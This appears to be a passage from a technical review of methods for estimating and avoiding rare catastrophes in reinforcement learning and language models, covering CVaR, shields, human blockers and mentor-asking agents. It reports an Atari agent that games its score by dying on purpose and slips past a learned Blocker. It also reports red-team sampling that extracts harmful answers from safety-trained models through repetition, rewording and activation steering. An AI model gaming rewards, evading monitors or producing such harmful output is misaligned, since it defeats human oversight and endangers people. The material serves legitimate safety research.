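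Importance sampling can put more bad episodes in each batch. In a second Tetris test, with a tail fraction of 1% and only 200 games per update, it more than doubled the speed of learning. Without it, only two games per batch would fall in the tail, and the milder one would set the cutoff v and so contribute nothing to the update.

### When a crash is the only loss

Suppose a crash in the running example has a loss of 1,000 and every other trip has a loss of 0. With p at 1 in 100,000, the mean loss is 0.01. The worst 1% of trips includes every crash, and one in 1,000 of those trips is a crash, so CVaR at a 1% tail fraction is 1,000/1,000 = 1.

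CVaR is a hundred times the mean, but it is no easier to estimate. In the 99% of 1,000-trip batches without a crash, both estimates are zero, and in a batch with one crash, both are a hundred times too high. Because VaR is zero, the CVaR gradient is the gradient of the mean loss multiplied by 1/α, and its noise grows by the same factor.

The general result follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Let a catastrophe cost ℓ and occur with probability p. For any v between 0 and ℓ, the expression to minimise is

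v + p(ℓ − v)/α = pℓ/α + v(1 − p/α).

If p is below α, this rises with v, so the minimum is at v = 0. If p is above α, it falls with v, so the minimum is at v = ℓ. Therefore

CVaR = pℓ/α when p < α, and CVaR = ℓ when p > α.

While p is below the tail fraction, CVaR ranks policies exactly as the mean loss does. A limit on CVaR is then equivalent to a limit on p. In the running example, requiring CVaR to be at most 0.1 is the same as requiring p to be at most 1 in a million. Combining CVaR with another goal, such as short journeys, has the same effect as making the crash penalty 100 times larger, which doesn't help.

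Once the crash probability p exceeds the tail fraction, CVaR no longer depends on p. Suppose the engineers choose a tail fraction of 1 in a million because they care about extremely rare events, and the car's CVaR is 1,000. If they make the car five times safer, the mean loss falls by four fifths, but CVaR stays at 1,000 because the worst millionth of trips still consists entirely of crashes.

The rescaling result also holds when catastrophes differ in severity. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, under the heading "Rare failures make CVaR a mean". In terms of losses, CVaR equals the mean loss divided by α whenever the chance of any loss is below α.

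### When ordinary losses fill the tail

Real trips also have smaller losses, from delays or hard braking. Suppose the loss on a trip without a crash follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that it exceeds x is e^(−x). Without crashes, the worst 1% of trips would have losses above 4.6, averaging 5.6. With crashes included,

CVaR ≈ 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 5.6 ≈ 6.6.

Crashes account for about 15% of CVaR, compared with 1% of the mean loss, but ordinary losses still make up most of CVaR. Halving the crash probability would lower CVaR by 0.5, while reducing every ordinary loss by a fifth would lower it by 1.1. In 99% of 1,000-trip batches, the ten worst trips are only late or uncomfortable, so the policy learns to reduce delays.

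Optimising CVaR is useful if the same behaviour causes the ordinary losses and the catastrophes. Suppose the loss measures how close a car came to hitting something, and the car's near misses and crashes both come from following other cars too closely. The worst 1% of a batch of 1,000 trips then contains ten informative near misses, and learning to avoid them also makes crashes rarer. The Tetris policy benefited in this way because risky stacks often led to poor games. But if the car brakes well in heavy traffic and crashes only because its camera misreads one kind of lorry, improving its driving in the worst 1% of trips won't prevent the crashes.

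A smaller tail fraction gives crashes more weight but requires more data. At a fraction of 1 in 50,000, crashes make up half of the tail, but each update requires 500,000 trips for the tail to contain ten trips.

### Why CVaR has no simple recursion

Most reinforcement learning relies on a *Bellman recursion*, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. A policy can then choose well from its current state without knowing how it got there. The recursion works for the mean because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. CVaR of a whole episode doesn't split up this way, because whether an episode belongs to the worst 1% depends on its total loss, including losses already incurred.

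For example, suppose VaR is 8, so the policy should minimise the average amount by which the total loss exceeds 8. At a junction, the safe road always adds 3 to the loss, while the risky road adds 10 one time in five and nothing otherwise. A car that arrives with no losses should take the safe road, because its total will be 3, while the risky road would exceed 8 by 2 one time in five. But a car that has already lost 8 should take the risky road, because its total would then exceed 8 by 2 on average, compared with 3 on the safe road.

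The classic remedy, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, adds a variable to the state. It can be thought of as a budget that starts at v and falls with each loss. Two cars at the same junction with different budgets are then in different states, and a Bellman recursion works again. The program solves the problem for every starting budget and picks the budget that gives the lowest CVaR.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, identify two weaknesses in this method. First, the learner gets no feedback until the end of the episode, when it is penalized for any overspending. Second, because every earlier reward is zero, a value of zero for every state also satisfies the recursion, and a program that starts from an unsuitable initial guess can settle on that useless solution.

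Their new operator charges the learner at each step for the overspending that the step adds:

penalty = (overspend after the step) − (overspend before it).

Suppose the budget is 8 and an episode has losses of 5, 2, 4 and 2, with no discounting. The old method gives penalties of 0, 0, 0 and 5. The new one gives 0, 0, 3 and 2, which have the same total but come when the losses occur. Muni and colleagues prove that the new recursion converges to the correct answer from any bounded initial guess. To make the calculation practical, they divide the range of possible budgets into a grid, and one run then yields policies for every tail fraction. In their experiments, the algorithms learned policies that traded some performance for safety.

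Redistribution lets a learner identify earlier which step caused a loss, but it can't help when no loss has occurred. If a crash is the only loss and its probability p is below the tail fraction, VaR is zero and the budget starts at zero. The new penalty is then zero at every step except the crash, where it equals the full loss from the crash, so the method is the same as ordinary training with a crash penalty.

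Other methods change the objective so that it can be computed recursively. One way is to apply CVaR separately at each step, but Muni and colleagues note that this need not reflect the worst episodes and often makes policies too cautious. They also report that a well-known attempt to break whole-episode CVaR into steps doesn't find the best policy. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning*, instead minimise the CVaR of the cost in a single period, once a system has settled into steady operation. This suits tasks such as replacing machines and managing energy storage, which they used as tests, but it treats ten bad days in a row the same as ten scattered across a year.

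### Getting more from each batch

The most direct way to get more tail episodes is to make bad conditions more common. Greenberg and colleagues did this in 2022 with the cross-entropy method. They found that a policy trained only on its worst episodes can get stuck, so they started with a larger share of episodes and gradually narrowed it to the worst ones. This let the policy learn from successes in difficult conditions. They reported less risky policies in maze navigation, driving and resource allocation, including in cases where the standard CVaR gradient failed completely. As Luo and Delage point out, the method requires control over some of the randomness in the environment. Engineers have that control when they make a road icy in a simulator, but not when they train on a real road.

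Luo and Delage's own method does not need such control. CVaR is the average of VaR, a quantile of the loss, over all tail fractions from 0 to α, so they add a second gradient that improves those quantiles. A neural network predicts the quantiles of future reward from each state and can learn from every step of every episode, so the second gradient uses the good episodes that the CVaR gradient discards.

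In one test, an agent had to cross a maze. The shortest path went through a square with a random reward whose standard deviation was 30, and a longer path avoided it. With a tail fraction of 10% and 20 episodes per update, the standard CVaR gradient never learned a reasonable policy. Early in training, the worst episodes all had the same score, so none was worse than the estimated VaR and the gradient was zero. This is the flat region in the rescaling result, where failures are more common than the tail fraction. The combined method quickly learned to take the longer path. Another method, return capping, also earned high rewards, but in some of its ten runs it didn't learn to take the longer path.

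The combined method also did best in a landing task, where touching down on the right half of the ground added a large random reward with a mean of zero. It was the only method that almost always landed on the left. In a pole-balancing task, the standard CVaR gradient did learn to avoid the region with random rewards, but more slowly. Luo and Delage haven't proved that their quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

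In these tasks, an agent meets the danger as soon as it enters the wrong region, and the tail fractions are 10% or 20%. The network's evenly spaced quantiles can be too coarse for rarer events. With 100 quantiles, the most extreme one marks the worst 0.5% of outcomes. In the running example, if a crash is the only loss, the correct value of even that quantile is zero at the start of a trip. The network would need more than 50,000 quantiles for one to fall among the crashes. It could indicate the danger in states just before a crash, but it would need crashes in its data to learn this.

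### Extrapolating the tail

*Extreme value theory* uses moderately bad episodes to estimate how bad the rarest ones are. In its peaks-over-threshold method, engineers choose a high threshold u and fit a curve to the amounts by which losses exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

P(L − u > y, given L > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

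The parameter σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ determines how slowly the probability of larger excesses falls. As ξ approaches zero, the distribution approaches an exponential one.

Take the car's ordinary losses, without crashes. In a batch of 1,000 trips, about 50 have losses above 3, and they exceed it by 1 on average. An exponential curve fits these excesses, and CVaR for a smaller tail fraction α is then

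u + σ(1 + ln(q/α)),

where q is the share of trips above the threshold. For the worst 0.1%, this gives 3 + 1 + ln 50 ≈ 7.9, which is correct. A direct estimate would have depended on a single trip.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) made this method practical for neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. An earlier version had to change each policy parameter separately and re-estimate the risk each time. Theirs calculates the whole gradient at once, treating the threshold as fixed during each update. If no threshold passes a statistical test of fit, it uses the ordinary estimate of CVaR instead.

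The researchers tested extrapolated CVaR on a financial problem in which a network trades a share every day to offset the risk of having sold an option. The share starts at 100, and the seller has to pay if it ends above 140 after 63 trading days, which usually takes a sudden jump in price. They trained one policy on ordinary CVaR and one on the extrapolated version, both for the worst 0.1% of losses. On 100,000 new price paths, the two policies had the same average result and similar 95th-percentile losses of 6.23 and 6.11. On 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of markets where the option paid out most, extrapolation reduced the average loss from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest from 114 to 84. The advantage persisted across training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

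Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this doesn't show an equivalent reduction in risk under normal market frequencies. In a separate comparison over four training runs, extrapolation lowered CVaR faster at first, but the two methods had reached similar levels after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data. The extreme losses also had the same cause as many milder ones. About 1 simulated path in 40 contained a jump, so even the smallest training set had over 1,000 paths with one.

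The proof that the risk estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes that all losses above the threshold follow one generalized Pareto curve. A separate failure mode breaks this assumption. When the rare crashes, each a loss of 1,000, are added back to the car's ordinary losses, most batches contain no crash, and the exponential curve still fits them very well. For the worst 1 in 100,000 trips, the curve gives an average loss of about 12.5, but those trips are the crashes, so the true average is 1,000.

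A test of fit can't detect the mistake, because it uses only the losses in the batch. Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that passing the test doesn't prove the curve is correct. Adding ordinary trips to the batch would make the prediction of 12.5 more precise but no closer to 1,000. Extrapolation is therefore most credible when engineers have reason to think the worst losses are larger versions of losses they have already seen, as with the jumps in the share price.

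### Choosing where to collect data

Testers who can restart a simulator in any situation don't have to run complete episodes. Bourigault and colleagues developed *tail-influence sampling* to decide which situations to test most when estimating a fixed policy's CVaR. The method first tries every combination of situation and action a few times and builds a rough model of what follows. It then uses the model to calculate how much the randomness in each combination affects the CVaR estimate, and divides the remaining tests in proportion to that effect.

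In a small grid world where an agent walks near a cliff, and with a tail fraction of 10%, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of running complete episodes with the same number of simulated steps. It was 41% lower than that of allocating tests according to how often each combination occurred.

The method's weak point is its first round of tests. If a car always fails in some rare situation, a few tests started there will reveal it. But if the car fails at a common junction only once in 10,000 passes, a first round of 100 tests there will miss the failure 99% of the time. The method might then assign the junction too few further tests. Bourigault and colleagues saw the method fail this way when they tested language models that repeatedly reviewed their own answers. They responded with an "anchored" version, which bases half of the allocation on how often each situation occurs.

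Another experiment tested whether focusing on the tail caused the improvement, by comparing the anchored method with an otherwise identical one that estimated the mean. On multiple-choice questions, with a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes, the tail-based version was clearly more accurate in 23 of 24 settings. On questions about financial reports, it was never clearly better and was clearly worse in 15 of 16 settings. Failures on many of the financial questions were rarer than the 10% tail fraction, so CVaR was only a rescaled mean. The mean-based version was easier to learn because it didn't have to estimate where the tail began.

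## Avoiding a catastrophe that has never been seen

The usual ways of estimating and reducing p depend on failures that somebody has already observed, simulated or at least described. Some catastrophes have never happened, and nobody has thought to simulate them. A learner can avoid one of these only with information from outside its own experience.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a driverless car meets a power cable lying across the road, and its training data contain no fallen cables. In one possible world, driving over the cable is harmless, and in another it kills the passengers. Everything the car has observed is the same in both worlds, so it has the same probability q of driving on in both. It therefore causes a catastrophe with probability q in the dangerous world and stops unnecessarily with probability 1 − q in the harmless one. These probabilities add up to 1, so neither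 more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm can make both small.

The agent loses little by stopping here, but sometimes no cautious option exists. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

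Exploring more thoroughly increases the risk of catastrophe. An agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment has to keep testing alternatives, since an untested one might be better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, for such an agent, every event eventually either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself. It still counts as optimal, because the definition compares it only with the best policy available from its current position.

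Plaut and colleagues list three kinds of assumption that avoid the problem: every error is recoverable, the learner already knows what is dangerous, or the learner can get outside help. The first rules out catastrophes, so a learner that could face one needs prior knowledge of the dangers or outside help.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

The most direct form of help is to have a person check every action before it takes effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this in *Trial without Error* (2017) with agents learning Atari games. When an agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier called the "Blocker", trained on the person's decisions, took over permanently. The researchers set its threshold so that it would miss as few dangerous actions as possible, even if it also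 blocked some safe ones.

The experiments used catastrophes that a last-moment change of action could prevent. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight eliminated catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and reduced deaths in Road Runner from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

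An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had performed much worse. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than moving on to the second. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker didn't stop this, presumably because that position looked different from its training examples. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its 20,000 training labels, and the retrained Blocker allowed a twentieth as many deaths.

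The human labour needed is

time = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophic one) × (catastrophic examples needed).

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The time was short because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. Once it had learned to avoid them, only about 1 observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, and collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player can fall from ledges in many different rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year. The car in the running example would need 12 million trips to attempt 120 crashes, which would take 23 years to watch at a minute per trip.

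Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. Agents caused far fewer catastrophes than with no oversight, but the rate did not seem to approach zero in any of the games. In Pong, catastrophes continued because of the kind of forgetting that intrinsic fear is meant to prevent. A trained agent attempted catastrophes in about 12 of every 1,000 episodes while it kept learning, and in 3 of every 1,000 once the researchers froze its network. It attempted none when the network was frozen and it always took its most probable action. During continued training, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between 1 in a billion and 30%. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned.

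A person watching the driverless car would probably recognise the fallen cable and stop the car in time, even if nobody had ever labelled one. But a classifier that takes over from that person may miss the cable if its training examples are all pedestrians and other cars, just as the early Blocker missed the corner of the screen.

### Shields

A *shield* is a filter that blocks certain actions in certain states. It sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. For example, if a policy would go straight with probability 50%, left with 30% and right with 20%, blocking "straight" raises left to 60% and right to 40%. If the shield blocks every action, the agent takes a default action.

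Engineers can write a shield's rules in advance, such as a limit on where a robotaxi may drive. Their knowledge supplements the training data, so a rule can prevent even the first accident if it covers the hazard. A rule against driving over unidentified objects would stop the car at the cable, but also at every plastic bag it failed to identify.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) build the shield from experience instead. Their method, ShieldPPO, adds a database to PPO, a common policy gradient method. When an agent takes a catastrophic action, the program stores the state and action and never allows that pair again. The method also needs a label identifying which action was the mistake.

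Real accidents don't come with a label identifying the mistake. A car that slides off an icy bend may have been certain to do so once it entered the bend too fast, in which case vetoing its last steering movement would not prevent the accident. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that accident investigators could identify the mistake, or that engineers could find it by running a simulator backwards. Their method also assumes that exactly the same state can recur and that the database fits in memory.

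ShieldPPO was tested on a grid where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but there were 2 × 10^25 possible arrangements of it. The agent saw only a code for the arrangement, not the lava itself, so that it couldn't generalise from one arrangement to another. In the single-agent test, ShieldPPO was the only method that reliably learned the best policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Ordinary PPO mostly learned to stand still, as did a tail-risk method, which made the fewest mistakes as a result. Ten agents sharing one database learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate databases.

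Sharing data lets every vehicle in a fleet learn from one vehicle's mistake, but one of them still has to make it. Suppose the running example's failure probability p, 1 in 100,000 per trip, came from 1,000 different situations, all equally likely. A fleet with a perfect shared database would have to crash 500 times, over about 69 million trips, to halve p.

A learned shield can't stop a car from hitting a cable until a car has already hit one. Even then, a shield that relies on exact matches would recognise only the same cable in the same place and light. A neural network trained on the database of recorded mistakes could generalise to other cables, but Shperberg and colleagues note that it might also block safe actions or allow recorded mistakes to happen again.

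### Asking a mentor

A person doesn't have to watch every action if the agent can tell when it needs help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this is enough. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is

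μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent never observes these probabilities. Its *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The total regret must approach zero as T grows. Reducing the average risk per step isn't enough, because a 99.99% chance of safety at each of 10,000 steps gives only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe overall. The share of steps on which the agent asks for help must also approach zero.

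Besides the mentor, the method needs an assumption called *local generalization*. An action that the mentor chose in situation x′ must be almost as safe in a similar situation x as the mentor's own choice there:

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × (distance from x to x′),

where L is a constant. A doctor relies on something similar in treating a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray as about equally likely to be cancer.

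These two inputs aren't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't learn from an answer in one section what to do in another. With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections get no question, and in those the agent chooses wrongly about half the time. A wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

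The main theorem covers mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning, where mistakes are never catastrophic. In that case, an algorithm exists for which both the regret and the share of questions approach zero. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers.
2. It looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
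3. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.

To improve its predictions, the agent also asks for help at random on a small share of steps. By local generalization, each wrong prediction adds at most Lε of risk. The number of wrong predictions grows slowly enough, and ε shrinks quickly enough, that the total added risk approaches zero.

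The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also seek reward and whose actions affect the situations they meet later. The agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and is never reset. Plaut and colleagues prove that its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and acts separately, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best there.

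This can take an extremely long time. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension, but with ten dimensions it allows questions on more than half of the steps. Reducing that share to 1% would take 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of recorded data could improve the bounds considerably.

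Whether the car asks for help with the cable depends on how it measures similarity. If the measure places the cable far from anything familiar, the car asks. But if the measure compares pixels, the cable might look very much like a strip of fresh tar that the mentor once drove over, and the car would drive on. Local generalization would then be false, because two situations that the measure treats as similar carry very different risks. A better description of the scene could separate them, but the theorem requires the agent to measure distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues call the related task of detecting unfamiliar inputs a major open problem. The mentor also has to answer before the car reaches the cable.

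### Beliefs with a grain of truth

An earlier result needs no mentor once the system is in use. *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea of Jessica Taylor's, treats the task as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how well it does. Here each option can be a complete policy. As in Christiano's batch version, catastrophes do no harm during an exploration phase. The learner then commits to one policy, aiming to maximise

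reward − (catastrophic risk)/τ,

where τ is a very small risk tolerance.

The extra input is a guess about where each policy's catastrophes lie. It must contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives every dangerous situation at least 1/*a* of its true share of the policy's catastrophic risk, where *a* is a known constant. The learner draws test situations from this guess. If dangerous situations always cause a catastrophe, each test of an unsafe policy exposes it with probability at least 1/*a*. By the rule of three, about 3*a* tests without a catastrophe are enough to rule out with 95% confidence that the policy is unsafe. If *a* is 1,000, about 3,000 tests are enough, whether the real failure probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10^20.

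The bound in *Online Learning 2* grows with a² instead of a, though according to the discussion below it, the square is almost certainly unnecessary. Either way, the number of tests doesn't grow as τ shrinks. The proof also assumes that at least one available policy carries no risk of catastrophe.

The guess acts as a proposal distribution, and the grain of truth is a stronger form of the support condition in importance sampling. If the guess leaves out fallen cables, no value of a is large enough, and a policy that drives over them can pass any number of tests. But the guess doesn't have to describe cables precisely, because the learner has a realistic chance of finding the failure if even one test in 10,000 includes a cable among other objects on the road. Plaut and colleagues' agent works without anyone imagining the hazard in advance, but it requires a mentor on call and a reliable measure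 of similarity.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that is more cautious when it is uncertain. The agent assigns probabilities to many *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions, and updates these probabilities as it learns. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

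Suppose the car assigns 90% probability to a model in which the cable is harmless, 9% to one in which it would scratch the car and 1% to one in which it would kill the passengers. Driving on is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0 in the three cases, and stopping is always worth 0.5. With β at 95%, the car keeps only the first two models and drives on, because the worst value of driving on is 0.8, which is higher than the value of stopping. With β at 99.5%, it keeps all three models and stops, because the worst value of driving on is now 0.

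The agent hands control to a mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. It also does so at random, more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent. Over time, the agent's reward becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

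The safety theorem uses the indistinguishability argument to the agent's advantage. Take any event that has never happened, and imagine a twin of the true world that behaves identically until the event and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation made before the event can count against the twin any more than it counts against the truth. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event for the first time is at least

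1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's initial probability divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within 1 in 10 million of certainty.

Nobody has to specify the catastrophe in advance, but the same reasoning can also lead the agent to avoid harmless new events. A sufficiently pessimistic car might not cross a new bridge until the mentor had driven it across.

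The theorem's key assumption is that the agent's models include both the true world and its twin. If the models can't represent a cable on the road, none of them predicts a disaster from driving over one, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. A class containing every computable model would include some that can represent the cable, but Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is practical only when its class of models is very simple.

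Imitation avoids some of this difficulty, because the agent has to model only the mentor's behaviour. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the mentor in control, a similar event stays unlikely with the imitator in control, even as the imitator asks for help less and less often. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers penalising a reward-seeking system for departing from an imitator's behaviour. An ordinary Bayesian imitator gives some probability to strange actions that it can't confidently rule out, and the system can exploit this. A pessimistic imitator instead keeps the system from doing anything the mentor might never do.

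If the demonstrator has never encountered a fallen cable, the imitator should be uncertain and ask for help. But the imitator can only be about as safe as the demonstrator. If human drivers go over fallen cables one time in a hundred, a faithful imitator will do so about as often.

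## Rare harmful outputs of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the models don't always refuse. If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. But as Angell and colleagues point out, a model that receives a million queries a day will produce such an answer about once a day on average. If queries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% after a day and 99.9% after a week. At this scale, the rarity of harmful answers offers little protection if a single one, such as working instructions for a weapon, could do serious damage.

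### Rare questions and rare answers

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Let r(x) be the probability that the answer to query x is harmful. The failure probability p is then the average of r(x) over the queries that users send.

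Suppose p, the overall chance of a harmful answer, is one in a million. One query in a million might always get a harmful answer while the rest never do, in which case testers have to find that query. Or every query might get a harmful answer one time in a million, in which case testers can use any query but have to ask it about a million times. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also ask repeatedly. If r(x), the chance that query x gets a harmful answer, is 1 in 1,000, asking 1,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer.

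### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured how often five safety-trained models gave harmful answers to 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. They used no *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They first collected one answer per request, built from the most probable token at each step, and then 10,000 random answers per request. A second model judged whether each answer was harmful. The shares of requests with at least one harmful answer were:

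| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the count rose from 1 request to 56. These are small models, and the result doesn't show how often larger ones fail.

The judge's mistakes matter more as the number of answers per request grows. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 50,000 harmless answers, about 18% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer among 10,000, even if the model never gave one. That would be enough to explain Olmo's whole figure. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes but don't report an error rate this small, which would be hard to measure.

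### A less safe variant as the proposal

Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled answers from a less safe variant of the same model, which gives harmful answers more often, and used importance weights to correct for the difference. They made the variant by shifting the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, in a direction associated with harmful answers.

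An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so it can degenerate on long answers. If the variant made each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the answer's weight would be about 1/17,000. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by using the variant to generate only the beginning of an answer and the original model to generate the rest. If the switch came after 20 tokens, the weight in this example would be about 1/2.7. They also blended the variant's token probabilities with the original's, which ensures that the support condition holds. They used a form of the cross-entropy method to choose the strength of the shift, the switching point and the blend.

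The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For instance, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. It helped more when the behaviour was rarer.

The check left out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain answers was harmful, so it covers only failures common enough to appear in a sample of that size. Some of the method's estimates are far too small to confirm by sampling, such as a 5 in a trillion probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request. Such an estimate could be much too low if the original model has a way of failing that the variant rarely reproduces. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training, which companies often keep private.

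Other methods sample only from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem, from the model's activations, more likely to become harmful. This resembles multilevel splitting and has the same difficulty with choosing a score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that computing the ideal score would mean solving the original estimation problem.

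### The same request in other words

An estimate for one query is a poor predictor of the risk from similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the refusals. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability from about 1 in a million to 19%.

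If users asked the 26 versions of that question equally often, the worst one alone would raise the average probability to at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A company that tested only the original would badly underestimate the risk, however precisely it measured r(x). It also needs to know how r varies across the queries people send.

### Estimating the probability of a rare input

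In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare inputs by estimating how often a model would choose one particular token when given a certain kind of input, such as computer code. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only the input varied. The tokens were a harmless stand-in for dangerous behaviour and had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

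The models were transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two or four layers. Each method could call the model 65,536 times. In that many calls, plain sampling would produce a 1-in-100,000 token 0.66 times on average and a 1-in-a-billion token 0.00007 times. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples. Even then, the rarest tokens would each appear only about four times, so their measured probabilities are uncertain by about half.

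Two of their four methods used importance sampling:

- **Independent token search** builds inputs from tokens that push the model towards the target, choosing each position separately.
- **Random-walk search** changes an input a little at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score.

The other two methods used *activation extrapolation*, which predicts rare behaviour from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The simpler version records how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each input and fits a bell curve to these gaps, so it doesn't need any input on which the target scores highest. If the gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, a gap of zero is five standard deviations below the average, and the estimated probability that the target scores highest is about 3 in 10 million.

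The second version, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each set of activations into a part that favours the target and a remainder. It then pairs each of these parts with every remainder, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which may produce the target. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, which may not be true in real models.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and that both did better than plain sampling. Quadratic logit decomposition was the better of the two extrapolation methods.

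### A ranking that depends on the scoring

The importance sampling methods owed part of their lead to a correction that testers couldn't make in practice. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the formula

loss = (true p/estimate) − ln(true p/estimate) − 1.

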